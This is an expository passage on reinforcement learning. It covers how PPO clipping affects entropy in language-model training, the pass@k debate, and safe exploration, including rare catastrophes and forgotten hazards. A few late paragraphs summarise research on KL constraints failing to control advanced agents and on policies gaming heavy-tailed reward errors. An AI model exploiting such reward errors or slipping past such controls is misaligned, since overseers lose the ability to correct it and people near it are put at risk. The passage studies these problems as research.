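$$U=\mathbb{E}(A)\,\mathbb{E}(h)-\mathbb{E}(A\,h)$$

$$C_{\text{low}}=p\;\mathbb{E}\left(\max(-A,0)\,(\mathbb{E}(h)-h)\ \middle|\ r<1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}\right)$$

$$C_{\text{high}}=q\;\mathbb{E}\left(\max(A,0)\,(\mathbb{E}(h)-h)\ \middle|\ r>1+\epsilon_{\text{high}}\right)$$

The step size is *η*, and *d*(*s*) is how often the old policy visits state *s*. The current policy draws a token below the lower limit with probability *p* and one above the upper limit with probability *q*. *U* is the change that would occur without clipping, and *h* is the score from the three-token example.

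A token whose ratio has moved a long way is usually a rare one, so its *h* is below average. The upper clip lowers entropy relative to an unclipped update, because it stops rare good tokens from becoming even more likely, which would have raised entropy. The lower clip has the opposite effect, since it stops rare bad tokens from becoming even less likely.

Park and colleagues isolate the effect of clipping by considering random rewards. If the advantage is independent of the answer and symmetric about zero, U is zero. The rewards contain nothing to learn, so any remaining trend in entropy must come from clipping.

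The direction of each effect depends on the shape of the distribution. Park and colleagues prove it for a single step from one sample, when that sample is a "head" token with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, ordinary clipping limits and a small step size, their condition gives a δ of about 0.013, so the head token needs a probability of nearly 99 per cent. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 63 per cent of positions had a token above 99 per cent before training, and 86 per cent did after 360 steps. The theorem therefore applies to most positions, but most of the model's entropy is in the others, where more than one token is plausible and the evidence is experimental.

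One experiment trained a network with the Qwen2.5-1.5B architecture from random weights, so its token probabilities started out nearly uniform. With random rewards, entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over the whole run, even with the clip tightened to 0.02 because the standard setting almost never took effect. In small pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, however, entropy fell under random rewards and symmetric clipping, because the upper clip had a stronger effect than the lower one. This may help explain an earlier finding that training on random rewards improved Qwen models' scores in mathematics. The training may have made the models commit to answers they already favoured. This does not explain why Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing.

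Park and colleagues ran the most direct test, using the real optimiser and real rewards. They gave Qwen2.5-3B one update, copied the complete training state four times, and made the next update with no clip, the lower clip only, the upper clip only, or both. They compared the entropy of the four copies on the same text, and repeated this for 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch. The lower clip raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, the upper clip lowered it by 0.0015 to 0.0016, and both together lowered it by about 0.0009. Because the copies differed only in the clip, this is much stronger evidence that clipping caused the changes than a comparison of separate training runs would be.

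To see whether the extra entropy is useful, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems, switching off each half of the clip in turn. The table gives averages over four benchmarks and three training runs, with standard deviations between runs. Pass@32 is the share of problems for which at least one of 32 answers is correct.

| Clip | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
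| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No lower clip | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
| No upper clip | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

Removing the upper clip left average accuracy about the same but raised pass@32 by 5 points, which means the model solved a wider range of problems without becoming more reliable. The size of this gain is uncertain because each version had only three runs. On MATH-500, the easiest of the four benchmarks by pass@32, average accuracy fell slightly and varied widely between runs.

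In a further 15 runs with different clipping limits, higher entropy was associated with higher pass@32 but had no clear relation to average accuracy. This fits poorly with the idea that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate, at least when clipping controls the entropy.

### Why a looser clip is not enough

A looser clip can delay an entropy collapse but not prevent it. When Park and colleagues trained on real rewards, entropy fell even with no upper clip. In their formula, this fall comes from U, which no clipping limit can remove. Wang, Xie and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for training with only one update per batch. All ratios then equal 1 and the clip is never active, but consistently rewarding likely tokens still lowers entropy.

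A higher upper limit also benefits common tokens. At 0.28, it no longer constrains a token with a probability of 0.8, as the earlier table shows. Chen, Shi and colleagues argue that a uniformly higher limit lets dominant tokens keep gaining probability, which concentrates the distribution further. They set the limits according to each token's current probability, so that rare tokens can change by a larger ratio than common ones, and vary the limits during training. One of their schedules raises entropy in the first half of training and lowers it in the second, because too much entropy makes training unstable.

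Clipping can also push entropy too high. In the 15 runs by Park and colleagues, entropy exploded at all three upper limits when the lower limit was 0.1, but not when it was 0.15. The lower clip normally protects rare tokens from further penalties. If it is too tight, it seems to protect so many tokens that the distribution spreads out uncontrollably. The clip is easy to adjust, but this sharp threshold makes it a risky way to control entropy.

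As the bandit showed, a limit on the ratio is much stricter for rare actions than a limit on the KL divergence, and the same is true for tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012 reaches the clipping limit, yet the KL divergence is only 0.00018 if the other probabilities shrink in proportion. Raising a token from 0.9 to 0.99 gives a ratio of only 1.1, which is within the limit, but a divergence of 0.14, about 800 times as large. The clip therefore stops a negligible change while allowing one that cuts the combined probability of all other tokens from 0.1 to 0.01. A higher limit allows slightly larger increases, but clipping still depends on the ratio.

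Cui and colleagues proposed to intervene on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance instead. *Clip-Cov* drops the gradients of some of these tokens, and *KL-Cov* applies a KL penalty to them. The team's results page for the training software verl, verl's *Recipe* (2025), compares both with DAPO's higher limit on seven benchmarks:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
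|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These published averages differ from the plain means of the seven scores by up to 1.3 points, but the higher limit scores below both covariance methods by either measure. Its effects on the larger model were also uneven, as the AIME 2024 score rose from 21.8 to 35.6 while the MATH-500 score fell from 84.2 to 77.2. The inventors of the two covariance methods ran this comparison themselves, so independent experience is of some value. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training runs, also favours Clip-Cov over a looser clip or a general entropy bonus. But it reports that Clip-Cov does not hold entropy at a target and does not prevent every collapse. In one run that did well early on, answer length later collapsed.

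### New solutions or sharper old ones

The gain in pass@32 bears on a larger dispute about whether RLVR enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with the *base models* they started from, using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

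Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Pass@1 has risen from 11 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A, so pass@256 has fallen from over 99 to 50 per cent.

Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images, using Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt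 (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

Yue and colleagues trained models with six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, and found little difference between them. They measured how far each trained model's pass@1 was below the base model's pass@256. On test problems similar to the training problems, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six. DAPO's higher clipping limit therefore did little to narrow the gap.

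A base model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck. But when Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest solved problems, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for most of them (24 out of 25 on one benchmark and 5 out of 6 on another). Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, where the code must pass every test. Their evidence is weaker for the claim that the trained model's solutions already lie within the base model's range. They base this claim on the high probability the base model assigns to those solutions, which they tested on only two problems.

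The best-known reply is NVIDIA's ProRL, which trained a model for much longer, using DAPO's higher limit and a KL penalty to keep entropy from collapsing. NVIDIA's researchers report that the longer training expanded the range of problems the model could solve. The KL penalty alone probably doesn't explain this, because Yue and colleagues found that a small one barely changed pass@1 and greatly lowered pass@128. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then levelled off or declined. Yue and colleagues had left open whether larger-scale training would change their result.

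Two papers continued the argument in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claims that training with a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* attributes the contribution of reinforcement learning to a few decisions that the base model would not make. Park and colleagues say their results support the more optimistic side, but they compared trained models with one another at 32 attempts. This shows that a different clip can reduce the narrowing, not that training produced anything the base model lacked.

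Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every token some probability, so a base model would produce any answer given enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If it solves a problem once in a million attempts, pass@256 will almost always count the problem as unsolvable. If training then raises the success rate to one half, most people would call that a new ability, even though the base model could already produce the solution.

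In practice, GRPO faces the same difficulty as the robot on the chain. With 16 answers per group, a solution that has a one-in-a-million chance per answer appears about once in 62,500 groups, and GRPO cannot reinforce it until it appears. Training on easier problems can help by making the individual steps of the solution more likely, much as starting the robot near the end of the chain did. *Distillation*, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, avoids the search. In the comparison by Yue and colleagues, a distilled model scored well above its base model at every *k*.

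### What entropy leaves out

Entropy loss explained only part of the narrowing in an experiment by Yue and colleagues. They raised the trained model's sampling *temperature*, which flattens the token probabilities, until its answers had the same entropy as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's at every *k*.

Token entropy counts all choices alike, whether or not they affect the solution. Suppose a model always uses the same method but picks "so" or "thus" with equal probability in ten places. Its answers have a total entropy of 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 nats. Another model uses a single token to choose between two methods with equal probability and doesn't vary otherwise, so its total entropy is about 0.69 nats. The first model has ten times the entropy, but only the second tries different methods.

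High entropy also does not mean that the search is making progress. In *What Broke & Why*, a run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy, but its accuracy kept fluctuating. Pass@k measures success more directly because it counts solved problems, but it takes a lot of compute at large *k* and needs answers that a program can check. It also can't distinguish a model that has found five methods from one that repeats the same method, if both reach the correct answer.

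## What safe exploration means

A policy may need to keep exploring to find the best actions, but while it explores it will sometimes try dangerous ones. Outside a simulator, a robot's fall does as much damage during training as it does afterwards.

*Safe exploration* is learning in which every policy that the learner runs keeps within the safety requirement. If training runs the policies π₀, π₁ and so on up to π_K, the condition is

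$$\pi_k\in\Pi_{\text{safe}}\quad\text{for every } k=0,1,\dots,K$$

where Π_safe is the set of policies that meet the requirement. As Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) point out in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, this is stricter than safe reinforcement learning in general, which may require only a safe final policy. The condition even includes π₀, which has not learned anything yet.

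### Other uses of the word "safe"

*Safe policy iteration* refers to methods that avoid updates that lower the expected return. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei reject this definition of safety because it mixes safety with performance. At the robot's door, for example, switching from the wall to the edge raises both the expected return and the number of falls.

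Other methods aim for a final policy that meets a constraint, even if the policy violates it during training. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) seeks a deployed policy without violations and assumes that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) records which algorithms guarantee safety during training and which only after convergence. Of the 18 listed algorithms that learn by acting under a limit on expected cost, only one has a guarantee during training. Seven of the eight algorithms for a fixed limit that must hold with certainty at every step have one, though such guarantees depend on assumptions about what the learner knows.

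Ray and colleagues measure safety during training by the *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It includes accidents that a test of the final policy would miss, but because it is an average, it can hide early violations. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe events per episode, and the robot causes 250 per episode in the first tenth of training and none afterwards. The average is 25, which meets the limit, although the early policies caused ten times that many.

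Robustness is also different from safe exploration. A robust policy still works when conditions differ from those expected, for instance when someone bumps into a robot. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) treats robust reinforcement learning and safe exploration as separate approaches. A robot may fall thousands of times while learning to withstand a push, and a robot that trained in an empty building without falling may still fall the first time someone pushes it.

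### Three strengths of requirement

Let the cost *c* at step *t* be 1 if an unsafe event occurs and 0 otherwise, and let an episode have T steps. The requirement can then take three forms, from weakest to strictest:

$$\text{Expected cost:}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\right)\le d$$

$$\text{Probability of any violation:}\quad P_\pi\left(c_t>0\ \text{for some } t\right)\le p$$

$$\text{No violation, almost surely:}\quad P_\pi\left(c_t>0\ \text{for some } t\right)=0$$

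"Almost surely" means with probability 1. The order from weak to strict assumes typical limits, with *d* well above 1 and *p* close to zero.

Ray and colleagues set *d* to 25 in episodes of 1,000 steps, for simulated hazards such as marked areas of floor and fragile vases. A limit on the average makes sense for wear, because wear accumulates. Suppose each unit of cost is a step on which the robot's knee motor exceeds its rated load. If the motor can withstand a million such steps, it will last about 40,000 episodes at an average of 25 per episode.

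Suppose each unit is a collision with a person. Ray and colleagues trained their simpler robots for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so the same limit would allow an average of 250,000 collisions during training alone. Wagner and colleagues draw the same distinction between wear and collisions, and argue that no positive threshold is acceptable when any cost means a catastrophe.

The average also hides how the collisions are distributed:

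| Collisions with people | Average per episode | Chance of at least one | Average at most 25? | Chance at most 0.01? | Never? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every episode | 25 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1,000 in one episode out of 40 | 25 | 0.025 | yes | no | no |
| 1 in one episode out of 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | yes | yes | no |
| None | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this with an agent that gains one point and suffers one unit of damage each time it goes left, until it goes right. If total damage in an episode must never exceed 5 units, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If only the average across episodes must stay at 5, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. A third of its episodes exceed 5 units of damage, and about one in 38 reaches 20.

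A limit on average use may be the wrong constraint, even for a resource. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. If the car's average consumption per trip equalled the battery's capacity, it could be stranded on about half of its trips.

The probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues use this to replace a limit on the probability with one on the expected number, which is easier to handle. Guaranteeing a collision probability of at most 0.01 this way requires an expected number of at most 0.01, which is 2,500 times stricter than a limit of 25. The replacement can also rule out policies that meet the original limit. For example, a policy that collides 1,000 times in one episode out of 1,000, and never in the others, has a collision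 probability of only 0.001 but averages one collision per episode.

A limit on the probability must also specify the period it covers, such as one episode or a whole training run. If each episode has a 0.001 chance of a collision, a training run of 10,000 independent episodes has a 99.995 per cent chance of at least one. To keep the chance for the whole run below 1 per cent, the chance in each episode must be no more than about one in a million.

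In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the violation probability of every policy during training, up to a margin for estimation errors. The chance that this guarantee fails grows in proportion to the number of updates. Their theorem requires at least 258,000 episodes per update to cover 1,000 updates with 99 per cent confidence and estimate each policy's violation probability to within 0.01. They acknowledge that their experiments with a humanoid robot and a drone do not meet all of the theorem's assumptions.

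A standard PPO policy usually can't meet the almost-sure requirement on its own, because its Gaussian or token distribution gives every action some probability, including actions that could cause a violation. Something must block those actions, or the robot must stay where none of them is dangerous. Both approaches require knowing beforehand which actions are dangerous and where. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out that a robot that learns about danger only from its own failures must fail a few times. They therefore limit the probability of failure instead of ruling it out.

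### Irreversible mistakes

Some mistakes end learning rather than just delaying it. An environment is *ergodic* if a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so the learner can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) note in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration methods assume ergodicity, although few physical systems are ergodic. A robot helicopter can't recover on its own from a crash, and our legged robot may not be able to climb back up the stairs.

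They define safety as the ability to return. Suppose someone recalls the robot at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. An exploring policy is safe at level *q* if there is a return policy such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left(P(\text{the robot gets home from } S_T)\right)\ge q$$

The expectation covers both chance and the robot's uncertainty about its environment. Moldovan and Abbeel don't require *q* to be 1, because there is almost always some small chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the system.

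The same return policy must work in every environment the robot considers possible. If the way back is either left or right and the robot does not know which, it is not enough that a way back exists. Averaging over the possible environments can also overstate the robot's chance of returning. Suppose a door behind the robot either always opens or never opens, with equal probability. In an averaged model, each push opens the door half the time, so ten pushes would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time, but the actual chance of getting out is 50 per cent.

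Safety in this sense is a property of policies, not of individual states or actions. If a plank has a 2 per cent chance of breaking each time the robot crosses it, one crossing is fairly safe, but the plank has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving 50 crossings. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute, although it rules out some safe policies.

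Ray and colleagues object that ergodicity rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. Ergodicity can also miss serious harm. A robot that knocks someone over may still be able to walk home, so it would pass the test unless the home state was defined to include that person being unhurt. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines ergodicity with a safety constraint. Its algorithm takes only actions already established to meet the constraint, and also checks that it can return.

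### Curiosity and destruction

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that thorough enough exploration conflicts with survival. Their agent acts in one endless run without resets and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its value converges with probability 1 to the best value it can still attain from its current position. An agent stuck at the bottom of a flight of stairs can meet this standard by doing as well as possible there.

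The theorem also requires the *No Heaven Assumption*, that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Under these conditions, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. "Inaccessible" means that the agent eventually has no recognisable opportunities left to cause the event with a probability above some fixed minimum. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome *incapacitated*, because an advanced agent that can act freely in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself.

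To see why, suppose the robot has jumped down the stairwell three times and will never do so again. There is a computable environment that matches everything it has seen but gives the maximum reward forever once it jumps a fourth time. In that environment, refusing to jump is not optimal. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment therefore has to jump a fourth time, then a fifth, and so on for as long as it can. If each jump has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 1,000 jumps is about 0.004 per cent.

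A second theorem reaches a slightly weaker conclusion for agents that are optimal only on average over time. Neither theorem shows when the destruction will happen, and both assume that the agent treats every computable environment as possible. If a designer programs the agent to know that jumping down stairwells is never worthwhile, it no longer has this reason to jump. The theorems also don't cover PPO, which has no such guarantee of optimality and can stop trying an action too early.

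An agent can also decide that further exploration is not worthwhile. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. After an unsuccessful try at step 100, the agent estimates a 1 in 103 chance that the second action will ever give a reward. On a scale where the familiar action is worth 0.5, another try is worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying. It may be wrong to stop, but it avoids the endless experiments that the theorem requires.

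Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent that explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the mentor takes over less and less often. The exploration is safe only if the mentor avoids dangerous actions.

### Why exploring less is not enough

A learner can become less safe as it explores less, although the theorem might suggest the opposite. At the robot's door, a policy that chooses either route with equal probability falls in 5 per cent of crossings. A policy that takes the edge 99 per cent of the time has almost stopped exploring, but it falls in 9.9 per cent of crossings because it has settled on the dangerous route.

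A large penalty for falling may not prevent this if falls are rare. If the edge route causes a fall once in 1,000 crossings, the robot has a 90 per cent chance of completing its first 100 without falling. By then, it may hardly ever try the wall.

Caution about costs can also keep a learner away from places where it needs to learn. Wagner and colleagues describe a case that amounts to a room with one safe and one unsafe action, where the learner must enter and then act safely to earn the reward. Constrained policy optimisation, a version of TRPO with a cost limit, never makes entering more likely, because that would raise the expected cost. If the policy initially enters one time in ten, it never earns more than a tenth of the best possible return, although always entering and acting safely would earn the full return without any cost.

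Avoiding such a room makes training safer but leaves the policy with little or no experience there. If a closed door forces the robot into the room after deployment, its network has to generalise from experience in other places. PPO also makes learning to avoid falls harder because it discards old data. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms without stored experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Once falls no longer appear in the batches, later updates may weaken what the policy learned about avoiding them.

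According to Yang and colleagues, safe exploration methods confine the learner to a *feasible zone*, a set of states and actions from which some policy can satisfy the constraint indefinitely. A very small zone is safe, but the robot cannot do its task there. Data from inside the zone can improve the robot's model of its environment, which can allow it to identify a larger safe zone. For example, the robot could measure its stopping distance five metres from the stairwell and use the result to decide how much closer it can walk.

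## Why steady improvement does not rule out catastrophe

Even if PPO met every assumption of the TRPO theorem, so that no update lowered the robot's expected return, training could still destroy the robot or injure someone near it. Expected return is an average, so it can rise while disasters become more common, and monotonic improvement only means that each policy's expected return is at least as high as the last one's. The trust region limits how much action probabilities change, regardless of what those actions do. In real training, a batch may also contain no sign of a rare hazard, and later updates can erase what the network learned about a hazard it no longer encounters.

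### Averages hide rare disasters

Suppose the current policy earns a return of exactly 10 in every episode. An update produces a policy that earns 12 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and −1,000 in the remaining one, when the robot falls on someone. The new expected return is 0.999 × 12 − 0.001 × 1,000, or about 10.99, so the update counts as an improvement. But the new policy causes about ten such accidents in 10,000 episodes, while the old policy caused none.

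The update would lower the expected return if the penalty for the accident were more than 1,988 points. If the accident happened once in a million episodes, the penalty would have to be more than about two million. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, make the same calculation for a car learning to overtake. Ordinary manoeuvres earn between −1 and 1, and an accident with probability *p* and penalty *r* lowers the expected return by *pr*. If *pr* is negligible, the learner may prefer a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres. To keep *p* at one in a billion, *r* must be far larger than a billion.

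The same trade can happen without an accident penalty. If the robot learned to cross by the edge in four steps instead of five, its average return on that route would rise from 5.31 to 5.38 even if it fell 18 times in 100 instead of 10.

### An unsafe start

Safe exploration requires the first policy to be safe, but monotonic improvement does not require anything of the first policy. A robot that falls in half of its episodes can raise its return at every update by walking faster in the other half.

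Even when updates make the policy safer, a trust region slows the improvement. Suppose each episode contains one decision at which the robot initially takes a disastrous action with probability 0.5. Each batch contains 1,000 episodes, and each update lowers this probability as far as a KL divergence limit of 0.01 allows. The probability falls to 0.43 after one update and takes 12 updates to fall below 0.001. By then the robot has caused about 2,300 disasters, although its expected return rose with every update.

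Some trust-region methods also limit a separate safety cost, but *ProSh* (2025) points out that they do not formally guarantee safe updates, even late in training.

### A small step can multiply a rare action

TRPO limits KL(old ‖ new), a form of the KL divergence that can stay small even when a rare action becomes many times more likely. The increase affects this divergence almost only through the probability it takes from the other actions.

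Suppose the robot has a one-in-a-million probability of jumping over the stairwell. The table shows how far one update could raise that probability under different limits. The first four limits are about equally strict for small changes to the probabilities of common actions.

| Limit on the update | Highest new probability |
|---|---|
| KL(old ‖ new) at most 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Loss of overlap at most 0.0025 | 0.005 |
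| KL(new ‖ old) at most 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 0.02 | 0.00014 |
| PPO's clip at 0.2, if the batch contains a jump | 0.0000012 |

The first limit allows a ten-thousandfold increase, and the overlap measure that Trivedi and colleagues propose allows about half as much. The *chi-squared divergence* divides the squared change in each action's probability by its old probability, so changes to rare actions count for much more. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that a simple method, training a policy to imitate its own successful episodes, has an implicit limit of this kind. The paper calls the method cautious and notes that this caution can severely limit improvement.

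TRPO averages the divergence over the visited states, which weakens the limit further. If the robot spends 1 per cent of its time at the stairwell and its policy stays the same elsewhere, the divergence at the stairwell can reach 1.0. The probability of jumping can then rise from one in a million to about 0.63 in a single update.

With exact advantages, an update would take the robot from almost never jumping to often jumping only if jumping raised the average return. Such an update could still be unsafe, since the policy with a one-in-1,000 accident also raised the average return. With advantages estimated from samples, one lucky jump in the batch may be enough to make jumping look good.

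PPO's clip is much stricter for a rare action that appears in the batch. Leaving aside overshoots, raising the probability of jumping from one in a million to 0.01 would take 51 batches, each containing a jump that looked good. But the clip depends only on the ratio and the sign of the estimated advantage, so the probability of a rare emergency stop that prevents accidents would rise just as slowly. The clip also does not limit changes in the probability of actions missing from the batch.

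One could instead measure every policy's distance from a fixed policy that people already trust, as language-model training often does with a KL penalty. The usual penalty, KL(new ‖ trusted), is larger for actions that were rarer under the trusted policy, but it grows only logarithmically with their rarity. If the trusted policy would produce some harmful answer once in a million attempts, a new policy that produces it every time incurs a penalty of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.014 per token, and it does not depend on how harmful the answer is.

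In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that a KL constraint is no longer reliable for controlling an advanced agent when the fixed policy is a prediction of what a trusted policy would do. They think present systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but their experiment with a language model suggests that the result may matter in practice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concerns rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that enormous errors are rare but still common enough to matter. With such rewards, a KL penalty may not stop a policy from earning a high measured reward without any real benefit.

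### Hazards that leave no trace in the data

A batch without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A policy that completes 2,048 independent trials without an accident could still have a true accident rate of about 0.0015 per trial, because a policy with that rate has a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without one. At that rate, we would expect about 15 accidents in 10,000 further trials.

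The time steps in a batch are not independent trials, so a batch of about 2,000 steps contains only two attempts at the whole task if each episode lasts 1,000 steps. A policy that had an accident in 78 per cent of its episodes would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing both without one.

Larger batches help, but not enough for very rare accidents. To establish with the same confidence that a policy has an accident less than once in a million episodes, the robot would have to complete about three million episodes without an accident. Each update also changes the policy, so earlier episodes are only partial evidence about the new policy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that if accidents have probability *p*, a learner needs about 1/*p* episodes on average to encounter one, so any algorithm that learns to avoid them by maximising expected return needs at least that many.

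A trust region cannot provide evidence of failures that are missing from the batch. If a shortcut succeeded every time in the batch, its estimated advantage is positive, and the surrogate objective rises as the shortcut becomes more likely. This happens whether the shortcut is safe or has only avoided failure so far, because the data would be the same in both cases.

### Dangers that a learner has stopped meeting

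A robot can also forget a hazard it has learned about. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, demonstrated this with a *deep Q-network* (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. As the policy improves, accidents become rare in the training data, so later updates can erase the network's low estimates for dangerous states. The policy then drifts back towards the danger until new accidents lower those estimates again.

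Their simplest test, Adventure Seeker, places a player on a slope where the reward grows with height. Each move takes the player left or right by about a hundredth of the slope's length, with some random noise. A player who passes either end falls off, and the episode ends. A good policy climbs to a safe height and stays there. The DQN soon learned to do this, but with further training it came to always move right, over the edge. On cart-pole, it kept failing at a constant rate.

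A large penalty for falling does not solve this problem. A DQN trains on a store of past experience, and Lipton and colleagues note that the penalty has no effect once the store contains no falls. Training more often on the stored catastrophes did not help either.

Their remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network to predict the probability F(s) that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. It keeps separate stores of dangerous and safe states and trains equally on both, so accidents never drop out of its training data. The DQN then learns from a reward reduced by

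$$\lambda F(s')$$

where s′ is the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On Adventure Seeker, with a warning period of five steps, every DQN with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 episodes. On cart-pole the warning period had to be 20 steps. With a shorter one, some runs still failed often, because the warning came when the pole could no longer be saved.

The results on Atari games were more mixed. Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. On Asteroids, intrinsic fear reduced catastrophes and raised the score. On Seaquest, it raised the score but left the rate of catastrophes about the same. They suggest that the policy may have traded lives for points, which again would let the average score rise without making catastrophes rarer.

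The paper also proves that the fear penalty lowers reward only slightly if an optimal policy rarely enters dangerous states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty has weight λ, and an optimal policy spends at most a share ε of its time in those states, the average reward per step falls by at most λε. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, the drop is at most 0.005.

Lipton and colleagues did not test PPO, so it is uncertain how often PPO forgets in this way. In one respect it has even less protection than a DQN, because it discards its data after each update. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) combines a similar remedy with a trust region. It keeps unsafe states in memory and adds a penalty for approaching them. The trust region helps here because a policy that changes slowly is more likely to keep meeting situations like those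 in memory.

In both methods, the agent learns about danger from experience. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, object that entering dangerous states may damage a real robot. They instead show the agent a few image sequences that lead to danger, and penalise it when its own experience resembles them. In a simulated street, the agent learned to avoid the danger and complete its task. The method depends on someone knowing the danger well enough to supply examples. It also depends on the threshold at which the penalty applies. Changing that threshold produced a range of behaviours that Sanchez and colleagues compare to anxiety disorders.

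### Why not make the penalty enormous?

One objection to much of this is that the designer chose the wrong reward, and should have made the penalty for an unacceptable accident so large that no gain could outweigh it. This works in simple cases. At the robot's door, the detour becomes the better route once the penalty for a fall exceeds about 10.1 points after discounting.

Theory supports the objection too. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study systems without randomness where failure, once unavoidable, happens within a limited time. They prove that there is always a finite penalty for failure above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it can, and is the best of the policies that do so.

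The necessary penalty depends on how long a failure takes. A robot that has lost its balance at the top of the stairs may take many steps to reach the bottom, and discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, their formula gives the following sufficient penalties in the worst case:

| Longest delay before failure (steps) | Penalty with γ = 0.9 | Penalty with γ = 0.99 |
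|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 23 | 13 |
| 50 | 2,150 | 68 |
| 100 | 418,000 | 177 |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a similar argument for a penalty that the agent receives at every step after a failure.

Randomness raises the penalty further. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, study tasks that always end, either safely or in an unsafe final state. Let R_min and R_max be the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. Their *Minmax penalty* is the reward

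$$\min\left(R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{K}\right)$$

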